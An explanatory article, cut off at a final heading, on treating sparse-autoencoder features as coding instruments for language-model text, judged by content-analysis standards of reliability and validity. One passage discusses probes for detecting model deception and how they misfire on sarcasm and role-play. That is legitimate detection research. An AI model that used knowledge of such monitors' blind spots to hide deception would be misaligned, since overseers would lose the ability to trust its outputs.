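# Interpretability Features as Measuring Instruments for Language-Model Outputs

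## How sparse-autoencoder features are used to code text

Content analysis is a group of research methods for describing large bodies of text, such as newspaper articles, speeches or interview transcripts, by sorting pieces of text into categories and counting the pieces in each. Researchers write a rule for each category, and people or computer programs apply the rules to every text. Klaus Krippendorff, whose 2004 textbook AcaWiki's *Content analysis* describes, defined it as a technique for "making replicable and valid inferences from texts" to the contexts in which people use them.

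A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It breaks the language model's internal activity into thousands of *features*, many of which become active on text with some recognisable property. Interpretability researchers, who study how AI models work inside, built SAEs to study the language model itself. Some now also use them to code text, often text from a different language model. For example, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* lists among its results a feature labelled "Polite hedging phrases used to soften or introduce statements". A researcher could take a thousand answers from each of two chatbots and count how many activate this feature. The counts would seem to measure which chatbot hedges more.

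Using an SAE feature to compare how often two chatbots hedge can mislead for three reasons. The feature might respond to something other than hedging. Another equally well-made SAE might have produced a different count. And even a feature that tracks hedging roughly well could make more mistakes on one chatbot's answers than on the other's, so part of the apparent difference between the chatbots would be a difference in error rates.

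Content analysts have terms for these problems. A *construct* is the property a researcher wants to measure, such as hedging or giving harmful advice. A *code* is the category a coder assigns to a unit of text, here either present or absent. *Validity* is the degree to which the code measures the construct. *Reliability* is the degree to which coding the same text again, with another coder or another instrument of the same kind, gives the same result. Researchers usually express reliability as a coefficient of agreement. A code can be reliable without being valid. For example, a feature that activated on every full stop would be extremely reliable but would not measure hedging.

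### From tokens to features

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and processes them through a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers called its *activation vector*. The vector depends on the token and everything before it, so the word "may" has one vector in a sentence about the month and another in a sentence about a possibility. The main attraction of activations for coding text is that they distinguish such uses, which a plain word count treats as the same.

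The individual numbers are hard to interpret, though. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text. The paper's proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that the model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it gives each concept a *direction*, meaning a particular combination of neurons, and the directions overlap. This works as long as only a few concepts are active at once. For example, *Gemma Scope* (Google DeepMind, 2024) notes that relativity is relevant to a question about Einstein and eggs to a text about omelettes, but relativity rarely comes up in connection with omelettes.

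An SAE tries to undo the overlap. It takes an activation vector $x$ with $n$ numbers and computes a much longer list $f(x)$ of $M$ feature activations, nearly all of them zero. From that list it then tries to rebuild the original vector:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The top line is the encoder and the bottom line the decoder. Training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. The function $\sigma$ is, in the simplest version, one that replaces negative values with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so $\hat{x}$ is just a sum of directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is. In the original design, training minimises this loss:

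$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The L1 penalty is the sum of all the feature activations multiplied by $\lambda$, and it pushes most of them to zero but also shrinks the rest. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drop the penalty and use a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, mostly train SAEs in which every feature has its own learned cut-off, below which its activation counts as zero. These methods affect which weak activations are set to zero, so when SAE features are used to code text, part of the yes-or-no decision happens inside the SAE, before the researcher chooses a threshold.

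The SAE that Nick and Lily used has 65,536 features, about 121 of which are active on an average token.

The training loss of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not refer to hedging or any other construct, and, as Google DeepMind notes, researchers never tell the SAE which features to look for. According to the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and whether the features match a structure the researcher has in mind is a separate question. In human coding, researchers usually start with a construct and write a rule for it, whereas a researcher using an SAE starts with tens of thousands of candidate features and looks for one that fits the construct.

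Sometimes an SAE has no feature for the property a researcher wants to measure. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find a planted set of emoji-filled Croatian texts with a small SAE of about 16,000 features, but none of its feature labels contained "Croatian" or "Slavic". They found labels for only 61,521 of the larger SAE's 65,536 features, and suggest that Goodfire, which released it, may have removed many of the harmful ones. This is probably a concern for anyone using that SAE to measure harmful advice.

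### How a feature gets its label

A newly trained feature is identified only by a number. To label it, researchers run a large body of text through the language model and the SAE, collect passages that activate the feature, and ask another language model to describe what those passages have in common.

The standard open-source procedure for labelling features comes from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). They collected activations over 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, they gave a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens emphasised and the strength of each activation listed after the passage. They put the cost at about $200 per million features, so people don't need to read the passages by hand and generally don't. Jiang and colleagues show the labelling model ten passages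 that activate the feature and ten that do not, and ask for the most specific property present in the activating passages and absent from the others. This contrast helps rule out properties that both sets share.

A feature's label depends on which passages the labelling model is given. Paulo and colleagues found that if the model is given only the strongest activations, it tends to write a concise, specific label that fits those passages but not the rest. If the passages come from the whole range of activation strengths, the label covers more of them but can become too broad to mean much. Narrow labels are a particular problem for coding, because a researcher who counts every activation, however weak, applies the label to passages of a kind the labelling model was not given. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, guard against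 this by sorting documents into bins according to how strongly they activate the feature, adding a bin of documents that do not activate it, and sampling from all of them.

Labels can also be wrong in ways that a quick check will miss. Gao and colleagues describe a neuron that activated at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" still scored high on an automated test, because the test mostly rewarded covering the true activations and gave little credit for excluding other text. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that causes the model to produce words about reputation and activates where such words are likely to come next. A coder who looked for those words in the text itself would sometimes not find them.

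Lamsiyah and colleagues seem right to treat a feature's description as a hypothesis about the feature's behavior, to be tested on passages that weren't used to write the description.

### Coding a document

Jiang and colleagues introduced the term *reader model* for the language model and SAE that process the text. The *source model* is the language model that wrote the text. The two can be different models. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-235B to play the board game Diplomacy and then coded its games with Gemma 3 27B as the reader, without using Qwen's activations. The method can also be used on text that no language model wrote. Dugan and colleagues cite earlier work by Movva and colleagues in which a feature for mentions of food safety problems predicted lower restaurant ratings.

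The usual procedure goes like this:

1. Pass the document through the reader model and record the activation vector of every token at the layer for which the SAE was built.
2. Apply the encoder, which gives each token a value for each feature.
3. *Pool* the values: for each feature $i$, take the maximum over all tokens $t$ in document $d$, so that $v_i(d) = \max_t f_i(x_t)$.
4. Apply a *threshold* $\theta$: code the feature as present if $v_i(d) > \theta$ and as absent otherwise.
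5. Count the share of documents in which the feature is present. To compare two source models, do this for the answers of each and subtract.

Jiang and colleagues in effect set $\theta$ to zero, so one active token anywhere in a document is enough.

Here is a made-up example. Someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and there are three answers to code:

- Answer A: "Probably four days, perhaps five."
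- Answer B: "Four days."
- Answer C: "Throw it out after four days. It may smell fine and still be unsafe."

Suppose the SAE has a feature labelled "hedging" and another labelled "telling the reader what to do", and each word is one token. The hedging feature has the value 2.1 on "Probably" and 3.0 on "perhaps" in answer A, and 0.4 on "may" in answer C. The instruction feature has the value 2.6 on "Throw". Both features are zero on all other tokens.

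| Answer | Hedging, maximum | Hedging present, θ = 0 | Hedging present, θ = 0.5 | Instruction, maximum | Instruction present, either θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | yes | yes | 0 | no |
| B | 0 | no | no | 0 | no |
| C | 0.4 | yes | no | 2.6 | yes |

Two of the three answers count as hedging with a threshold of zero, but only one does with a threshold of 0.5. The instruction feature gives one in three at either threshold. A human coder would probably code answer C as not hedging, as the higher threshold does, because "may" belongs to a warning and the advice itself is quite firm. But someone has to read the answer and decide what hedging means, because the activations alone are not enough to determine that.

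The coding also depends on how a feature's activations are pooled across an answer. Yan and colleagues used four rules: whether the feature was active at all, the maximum, the mean and the sum. They kept all four because the results were "diverse and complementary". In the example, the mean hedging value is 1.02 for the five words of answer A and about 0.03 for the fourteen words of answer C, so the mean nearly erases the one weak activation in C that the maximum preserves. Adding words to an answer can raise its maximum but never lower it, so under the usual procedure a source model that writes long answers is more likely to be coded as hedging, and as nearly everything else. Taking the mean removes that advantage but can hide a single important sentence in a long document.

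Researchers also choose which tokens to pool. Yan and colleagues counted only activations on text that the player model had written, leaving out the system prompt and the messages from the game. Otherwise, a feature could be counted as present in a source model's behavior because of something in its instructions. Dugan and colleagues did not use a threshold. To tell AI-written text from human text, they fed the numerical maxima to a simple statistical classifier.

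### What a text contains and what its source model intended

If the count passes these checks and the hedging feature does pick out hedged answers, we can fairly say that one chatbot's answers contain more hedging than the other's. The feature is not direct evidence that the chatbot was less certain or was trying to avoid blame. Those claims are about what happened inside the source model, while the activations come from a reader model, Gemma or Llama, processing the finished text.

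SIUE SIM Lab's *Content Analysis* explains that content analysis describes the characteristics of messages and cannot reveal the intentions of the people who made them. This limit is easy to overlook with language models because the features used to code the text are made of activations, and a feature labelled "deception" sounds like a finding about a mind.

The difference matters most for deception, because a statement can be false without any intention to deceive. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research on misaligned AI, includes a test of this with probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations. The test texts looked deceptive but had no deceptive intent: sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, a character with the beliefs of a medieval peasant, and an actor rehearsing a deceptive line. The probes often flagged these texts as deceptive. Their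 error rates do not carry over to SAE features, but a feature labeled from a few dozen short passages is unlikely to detect intent better than classifiers built to find deception. It might still be good at finding false or insincere statements, which is what researchers need for many purposes.

SAE features can describe the source model's own internal state if the reader and the source are the same model and the researcher supplies the full original prompt along with any hidden reasoning. This is because a language model computes the same activations for a token when reading it back as when writing it, provided that everything before the token is the same. SAEs were originally meant for studying a model's internal state, and Google DeepMind (2025) presents Gemma Scope 2 as a microscope for its own Gemma models for this purpose. Even then, Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, a feature that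 predicts some behavior may not be a variable that the model uses to produce it. To show that it is, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the behavior changes as predicted, with controls for the damage that the change itself does.

Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. That is a serious gap in an explanation of how a model works, but coding text requires only a convenient description that tracks the construct across texts.

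A feature-based description of a text still depends on the reader. Krippendorff held that texts have no "reader-independent" qualities, though he was writing about human readers. In feature-based coding, the reader is a specific language model with a specific SAE, layer, label, pooling rule and threshold. Changing any of these can change the count even if the texts stay the same.

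## The standards content analysis sets for a coding instrument

People who read the same text often disagree about what it contains, so content analysts long ago had to work out when to rely on a coder's results. Their tests carry over to SAE features fairly directly. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) includes measuring instruments, judges, and human observers among the coders whose agreement his coefficient can assess. A researcher can therefore treat a feature as one more coder and check it roughly as they would check a student hired to read a thousand chatbot answers.

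### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

Krippendorff's *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-coding program, separates three kinds of reliability by the errors each can reveal.

*Stability* is the degree to which one coder gives the same codes to the same documents a second time. People get tired, and their idea of a category drifts. But if the reader model, SAE, pooling rule and threshold stay the same, a feature gives a text the same code every time, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. This is true of almost any computer program, so we learn very little from stability alone. It still has some practical value, because a researcher who has downloaded the reader model and the SAE can repeat the coding years later. A provider can change a closed commercial model without anyone noticing, which is why Birkenmaier, Lechner and Wagner (2023) generally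 avoid such models in *ValiTex*, a framework for validating computational measures of text.

*Reproducibility* is the degree to which different coders, working independently from the same written instructions, arrive at the same codes. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, consider it the strongest kind of reliability that researchers can feasibly test. It is awkward to apply to a feature, which does not follow written instructions and gets its label only after training. Researchers can turn the label into a coding rule, give the rule to people, and compare their codes with the feature's. They can also train a second SAE on the same reader model, or switch to another reader model, and look for a feature that picks out the same texts. These comparisons could easily give different results. For example, a feature might reappear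 in every retrained SAE even though its codes for hedging differ from people's.

*Accuracy* is agreement with a trusted standard. It is better evidence than reproducibility, but as Krippendorff notes, such standards rarely exist, and if one existed for every text, coding would be unnecessary. Jiang and colleagues did have a standard for the Croatian texts in their experiment, because they had planted those texts themselves. Hedging has no such standard. A feature's reported "accuracy" on a property like that is usually its agreement with another fallible coder, either a person or an LLM judge (a language model prompted to decide whether a text has the property).

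### Krippendorff's alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of texts that two coders code the same way. It is misleading when a property is rare, because two coders who nearly always say "absent" will agree nearly always. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement observed between the coders, and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect if the codes had nothing to do with the texts. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Alpha is negative if the coders disagree more than they would by chance. For two coders and a yes-or-no code, Krippendorff gives a version that is easy to work out by hand:

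$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{(n-1)\,o_{01}}{n_0\,n_1}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of codes (two for each text), $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of "absent" and "present" codes, and $o_{01}$ is the number of texts on which the coders disagree.

Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024), in *K-Alpha Calculator–Krippendorff's Alpha Calculator*, take the usual cut-offs from Krippendorff's textbook. An alpha of 0.80 or more is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 supports only tentative conclusions, and data with a lower alpha are generally too unreliable to use.

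Suppose a person and a hedging feature each code the same 100 chatbot answers:

| | Feature: present | Feature: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: present | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Human: absent | 4 | 85 | 89 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers out of 100, which sounds good. There are 200 codes, of which 20 are "present" and 180 "absent", and there are 10 disagreements. So

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{199 \times 10}{180 \times 20} \approx 0.45$$

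This is well below 0.67. A feature that never activated would have agreed with the person on 89 answers, only one fewer, and its alpha would be about −0.05. The same ten disagreements would lower alpha much less if the property were common. With 45 answers coded "present" by both the person and the feature, and 45 coded "absent" by both, alpha would be about 0.80.

If we take the person's codes as correct, the feature's *sensitivity*, the share of hedged answers on which it activates, is 5 out of 11, or 45%. Its *specificity*, the share of unhedged answers on which it stays inactive, is 85 out of 89, or 96%. The person coded 11 answers as hedged, and the feature activated on 9. A paper that reported only these totals would make the feature look quite accurate, because its six misses and four false alarms nearly cancel. There is no reason to expect them to cancel on another chatbot's answers.

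Some researchers think that chance-corrected coefficients are too harsh on rare codes. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) mentions Gwet's AC1, an alternative proposed for lopsided categories that estimates chance agreement differently. AC1 is about 0.88 both for the table above and for the feature that never activates, so in this case it doesn't distinguish a poor instrument from a useless one. For rare properties, it seems better to report alpha together with sensitivity and specificity.

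Alpha is also an estimate from a sample. If the feature had caught one more of the six answers it missed, alpha in the example would rise from 0.45 to 0.52. Hayes and Krippendorff recommend resampling the data thousands of times to get a confidence interval. In their example, five people rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles and reached an alpha of 0.76, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. They estimated a probability of about 95% that the true value was below 0.80. ATLAS.ti's manual page *Sample Size and Decision Rules* gives the rule of thumb that a sample should be large enough to produce at least five chance agreements on each code. Two coders who each say "present" on a random tenth of texts will both say it on about one text in a hundred, so the hedging example would need around 500 answers.

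### What human coders achieve

An alpha of 0.45 is within the range that people reach on similar tasks. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one concept from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts at random for each. All three are PhD students in political science or public policy, and they coded every text independently from the same written rules. Their alphas ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning down to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. Only one of the 14 reached 0.80, and only three reached 0.67. Concepts about the manner of a text are probably the closest to hedging, and they were among the hard ones to code, with moral rhetoric reaching 0.46.

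Alpha was low for rare codes. In four studies where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, the coders agreed on more than 85% of texts but had alphas below 0.45. For one of these codes, commercial issues, agreement was 90% and alpha was 0.37, slightly lower than the alpha between the person and the feature in the example. So on a rare code, a feature with an alpha of 0.45 could be doing about as well as a second person would.

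Rarity doesn't fully explain low reliability, though, because people can agree on a rare code if it is clear enough. For negative campaigning, the coders agreed on 98.7% of texts, which, with the alpha of 0.87, implies that only about 5% of the labels were positive.

This makes it hard to choose a fair benchmark for a feature. Nakamura and colleagues argue that human labels should not automatically take precedence, and that researchers should compare the agreement between a machine and people with the agreement among people. They ran 13 language models on the same tasks. In the seven studies where people agreed more, the average alpha among people was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the average among people was 0.28, and those same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

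The same comparison would work for features. At least two people would code the texts, and the feature should agree with them about as well as they agree with each other. But if the people's agreement is only 0.28, a feature that meets this standard has matched a rule they could not apply consistently. The three coders also had no training or pilot round and did not discuss difficult cases, so a trained team would probably agree more and give the feature a higher standard to meet. The fixed cut-offs are still useful for deciding whether anyone should draw conclusions from the codes, and 0.45 is too low for this even if no human could do better.

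Researchers can learn more from the human codes by separating the texts on which coders agree from the texts on which they disagree. In the seven more reliable studies, the language models agreed with a third coder on about 89% of texts when the other two coders had agreed, and on about 66% when the other two had disagreed. A feature's failure to detect hedging is an error when every coder considers the answer hedged, but much less clearly so when the coders are split.

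### Kinds of validity

Validity depends on how the construct is defined, and ordinary words are usually too loose to define it. Nakamura and colleagues use a distinction that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier drew in 2001 between a *background concept*, the whole range of meanings people attach to a word, and a *systematized concept*, the specific version a study adopts. In everyday use, "hedging" covers tact, caution, evasion and honest doubt, but a study might define it as "the writer marks their own factual claim as uncertain". Whether a feature is valid can depend on which version the researcher chose, even if its activations are the same.

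Researchers traditionally divide evidence of validity into several kinds. *Face validity* means that a measure looks right on inspection. *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2022) cites the methodologist Robert Weber's observation that content analysts often check only this. Researchers usually establish a feature's face validity by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and finding that the label fits. This is weak evidence because a language model wrote the label from similar passages. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, a web page that assesses SAE features against standards from several sciences, calls this check circular.

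*Content validity* means that a measure covers the whole construct. English speakers hedge with "may", "perhaps", "in my experience", "I could be wrong" and "as far as I know", so a feature that activates only on modal verbs covers only part of hedging. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, describes the same danger in tests of language models, where it is called construct underrepresentation. A researcher could list the forms of hedging in advance and check the feature on each. If several features cover different forms, combining them would find more hedging but also add up their false alarms.

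*Convergent validity* means that a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct, which for hedging could be human codes, an LLM judge or a list of hedging words. These count as separate evidence only if their errors are independent. Marston and colleagues point out that coders with the same limitations can agree and all be wrong, and that a model can match human labels by relying on keywords without capturing the intended meaning. An LLM judge might well be misled by the same words as the feature, especially if the judge and the reader model were trained on similar text.

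*Discriminant validity* means that a measure does not track things it is supposed to be distinct from. For a deception feature, Mechanistic Validity suggests sarcasm, fiction and hypotheticals as test cases. The polite-hedging label does not separate politeness from hedging. To find out which the feature tracks, a researcher could write some polite, certain answers ("Thank you for asking! It is four days.") and some rude, uncertain ones ("How should I know? Four days, maybe.").

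*Criterion validity* means that a measure predicts something outside the text that it ought to predict. If the hedging feature works, readers should rate the writer as less sure in answers where the feature activates. Birkenmaier and colleagues warn that such a relationship is not enough, because a badly biased measure can also seem meaningfully related to an outside criterion. For example, if long answers sound less sure, a feature that mostly tracked length would pass this test.

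Researchers in psychology and education used to treat these as separate types of validity, but now mostly treat them as different sources of evidence for one conclusion. ValiTex accordingly sorts the evidence by source. *Substantive* evidence is the reasoning that links the construct to the text, *structural* evidence comes from examining the model and its output, and *external* evidence comes from comparison with independent information. The framework has a checklist for each of seven kinds of method, from word lists to topic models, and recommends comparison with human-coded texts for all seven.

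SAE features are not on the list. They are closest to topic models while a researcher is still looking for categories, and closer to an ordinary classifier once the researcher has picked a feature and started counting. ValiTex treats functional and counterfactual tests as optional for every method. Functional tests use specially written texts, like the rude and polite answers above. Counterfactual tests make one change to a text, such as deleting "probably", and check whether the code changes too. Both should arguably be compulsory for features, because a researcher cannot tell from the SAE which property of a passage activated a feature.

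### Codebooks, blind coding and held-out texts

A codebook is the written set of rules that coders follow. Hoyle and colleagues describe how researchers usually produce one when they start without fixed categories. Several people read samples of the texts and propose categories, then reconcile their proposals and write definitions. Two or more people code a sample independently, and if alpha is too low, the team revises the rules and repeats the process.

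A feature label gives far less guidance than a codebook. The polite-hedging label doesn't specify whether "may" in a food-safety warning counts, whether one "perhaps" is enough in a long, confident answer, or how to code a quotation in which someone else hedges. If a person's coding differs from the feature's in cases like these, nobody can say which is wrong.

Better coding rules can raise agreement a lot. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one of their harder concepts, a foreign adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Some of the increase might have come from coding the same 100 texts a second time, but most of the recent language models, which had no memory of the first round, also improved.

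The codebook also has to state the *unit*, the piece of text that receives a code, and the *context*, the surrounding material a coder may use to decide. These often differ. For example, the unit might be a single answer, but a coder has to read the question to tell whether "Yes, that's fine" is harmful advice. Krippendorff gives the example of "blue" and "red", whose meanings depend on whether they describe a traffic light or a political party.

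For a feature, the context is everything the researcher passes through the reader model before the token in question, and nothing after it. In the answer "You should probably double the dose, is what a careless doctor would tell you," the reader model processes "probably" before it reaches the careless doctor. With maximum pooling, an activation on that word stays in the result whatever comes later, whereas a person reads the whole answer before deciding. A fair comparison should at least give the coders and the reader model the same material, including the user's question if the coders see it.

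The coders also have to be independent. Krippendorff requires them to work only from the same written instructions and not to discuss the coding with each other. Coders who are close acquaintances, have a stake in the result, are trained in undocumented ways, or settle doubts by consensus will tend to agree more, but their codes won't be more reproducible. Coders checking a feature also shouldn't see which words activated it, since a highlighted "perhaps" is a strong hint. In a comparison of chatbots, they shouldn't know which chatbot wrote the answer. An interpretability researcher who has spent a week studying a feature is probably a poor choice of coder for it.

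The test texts should have played no part in writing the label, choosing the feature or setting the threshold. According to Hayes and Krippendorff, they should also be a random sample, or close to one, of the texts that the study is about. If a property is rare, most texts in a random sample will not have it. Researchers can instead take 50 answers on which the feature activated and 50 on which it did not, if they weight each group by its true size afterwards. With the rates in the hedging example, the person would find hedging in about 28 of the first group and 3 of the second. Without weighting, the feature would appear to catch 28 of 31 hedged answers, a sensitivity of 90%, when the real figure is 45%. The error arises because the misses are spread thinly over the many answers on which the feature is inactive, and the sample contains very few of those answers.

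### Topic models as a precedent

Social scientists have already faced a similar situation with topic models, which sort documents into themes without any labelled examples. The classic version, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), represents each topic as a list of words with probabilities, and each document as a mixture of topics. As with an SAE, the researcher labels the categories after the model has produced them, for example by looking at a topic's most probable words, "artist, museum, exhibition", and naming it "art".

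Hoyle and colleagues looked at 50 studies from outside computer science that used topic models, and found that 94% used them to discover categories and 64% used the resulting proportions to code individual texts. Developers mostly judged new models by an automatic score for how well a topic's top words go together. Earlier work had found that this score exaggerated the differences between models compared with human judgments. Of 35 papers that introduced new neural topic models, none compared models on stability and only six compared them on agreement with human categories.

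The team tested topic models as coders by running LDA, in an older program called MALLET, and four neural topic models on about 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of US congressional bills. They trained each model ten times with different settings, matched topics across runs, and measured how much the top words differed, from 0 for identical lists to 1 for no overlap. With 50 topics on the bills and the smaller of two vocabularies, the average distance was 0.28 for MALLET and between 0.51 and 0.77 for the neural models. MALLET's topics also generally matched the human categories best, although some neural models came close. Sensible default settings narrowed the gap between MALLET and the neural models but did not close it.

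In one of their examples, a topic's top words in one run of a neural model included "tropical", "storm" and "hurricane", while the most distant version of the topic in another run had "extratropical", "dvorak" and "southwestward". Anyone would label both as weather, but the two lists could pick out different articles. Similarly, features with the same label in two SAEs may not code the same texts. Merging the ten runs of a topic model gave better agreement with human categories than the median single run in 97% of cases, and something similar might work for SAEs.

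The connection may be more than an analogy. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, start from a version of LDA for vectors. They suppose that a document's vector $x$ is a mixture of topic directions, the columns of a matrix $W$, plus random noise. The shares of the topics are $\theta$, which add up to 1, and the total strength is $s$. Writing $a = s\theta$ for the strength of each topic, they look for the most probable $a$ given the vector, and find that it minimises

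$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert x - Wa \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert a \rVert_1$$

This has the same form as the original SAE loss. The squared error comes from assuming the noise is Gaussian, with variance $\sigma^2$. The other term comes from assuming large total strengths are exponentially less likely, at a rate $\beta$. Since the shares add up to 1, the total strength is the sum of the entries of $a$, which is the L1 penalty.

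The derivation needs strong assumptions, including that each vector is the sum of many small contributions and that the strengths of different topics are independent, which probably isn't true of hedging and apologising, for example. It also concerns one vector for a whole document, whereas the usual coding procedure runs the SAE on each token and pools afterwards. Still, Girrbach and Akata conclude that features are better understood as themes than as controls for steering a model, which suits people who want to code text. The lessons from topic models apply even if the derivation doesn't hold exactly, because they come from how people use the categories.

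### Can a feature be invalid if nobody set out to measure anything?

One might object that validity is the wrong standard for SAE features, because training produced the hedging feature and nobody designed it to measure hedging. On this view, if the feature turns out to activate on politeness, someone should correct the label, and the feature itself is fine.

There is something to this. If the construct is defined as "whatever activates feature 4,211", then the feature is perfectly valid, but only because the claim no longer tells us anything about hedging. Freiesleben sets out three philosophical accounts of validity, and the objection does differently on each:

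- On the *inferential* account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, what has to be justified is the conclusion that someone draws from a score. "This chatbot hedges more" can then be unjustified even if every activation is correct.
- On the *nomological* account of Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from a network of relations to other constructs and to observations. A numbered feature has no such meaning until someone predicts, for instance, that it will activate more when writers have to guess.
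- On Denny Borsboom's *causal* account, a measure is valid if the property exists and differences in the property cause differences in the measurement. This is the most favourable to the objection, since a feature could respond to a real property of text that nobody has named. But the researcher would still have to find out which property it is.

Freiesleben favours the nomological account for capabilities such as reasoning, whose meaning is still disputed. The inferential account seems enough for counting hedged answers, and on that account the objection fails once a researcher uses the label in a finding.

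Correcting the label does not always solve the problem, either. *Towards Monosemanticity* describes a neuron that responded to four unrelated kinds of text, and no accurate label for it would name a property anyone would want to count. Sometimes the accurate label names a property the researcher has no interest in, so the original question remains open. A researcher who changes the label after seeing which chatbot scored higher also has to test the new label on fresh texts. Otherwise, they could keep changing it until the result made a good story. Content analysts who find their categories by reading also begin without a construct, but they still have to define the categories and show that other people can apply them.

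Some interpretability researchers now ask for similar care in their own field. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose principles for explaining how neural networks work, all based on the principle that every inference depends on how the researcher measured. They note that when researchers run the common experiment of replacing some of a model's activations to see what changes, the results can vary with the metric. They also note that SAE features are not the only way to break down a model's activity. *Mechanistic Validity* goes further, arguing that the instrument creates the object, because the features do not exist as a set until someone trains the SAE. Hedged sentences, however, exist in the text whether or not any SAE has a feature for them.

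## Whether feature labels agree with human judgment

The most direct way to check a feature's label is to have people read texts and decide where the label applies, then compare their decisions with the feature's activations. But an SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have another language model do the reading. The resulting score is often called an auto-interpretability score, and many claims that an SAE's features are "interpretable" rely on it.

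### How automatic scoring works

An automatic score treats the label as a prediction. A *scoring model* receives the label and some passages, but not the activations, and has to predict where the feature is active. The usual tasks are:

- *Simulation*, which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2023 for labelling neurons. The scoring model predicts an activation strength for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and the real strengths.
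- *Detection*. The scoring model reads whole passages and picks out those that contain at least one activating token.
- *Fuzzing*. Each passage has some tokens marked, and the scoring model decides whether these are the tokens that activate the feature.

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, compared these tasks in a 2024 blog post. Its detection test used 50 passages that activate the feature, five from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and 20 random passages that do not. Its fuzzing test used 70 activating passages, with the activating tokens marked in 50 and random other tokens marked in 20. At the time, scoring a million features with GPT-4o mini cost about $125 by detection or fuzzing and $4,700 by simulation.

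All three tasks detect overly narrow labels better than overly broad ones. For the neuron that activates on "don't stop" and "can't stop", the label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it fits every activating passage. Random passages seldom reveal the error because they rarely contain the word.

In a hypothetical study of hedging, a feature activates only on hedging in medical advice, but the labelling model calls it "hedging". The test has 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random web passages that do not. All of the first 50 contain hedging, as do five of the others, so a scoring model that applies the label perfectly gets 95 out of 100 right. A researcher then runs the feature on 1,000 chatbot answers, of which 400 hedge. Only 100 of those 400 give medical advice, so the feature misses the other 300 despite its label's score of 95%. The label scores well because the test, like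 the unweighted sample of 50 and 50 answers in the previous section, contains very few passages that the feature could miss.

Harder counterexamples would help. EleutherAI tried taking them from passages that activate features with similar directions, but it did not fully account for features that activate together and considered the results preliminary. When the team inspected individual features, it found a more basic problem with its fuzzing test. The scoring model was failing to reject passages with the wrong tokens marked, even though those tokens were random.

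A yes-or-no test also ignores how strongly a feature activates. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) made correct labels for 80 artificial features, and wrong labels that swapped strong and middling activations. Yes-or-no and fuzzing-style scores were higher for the correct label on at most 22 of the 80, which is unsurprising because the wrong labels still correctly described when the feature was active. But anyone who sets an activation threshold above zero may be left with passages that the label doesn't describe.

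Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. EleutherAI found that the same label gets different scores depending on the size of the scoring model, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in such scores to choices in the scoring pipeline.

### Tests with human raters

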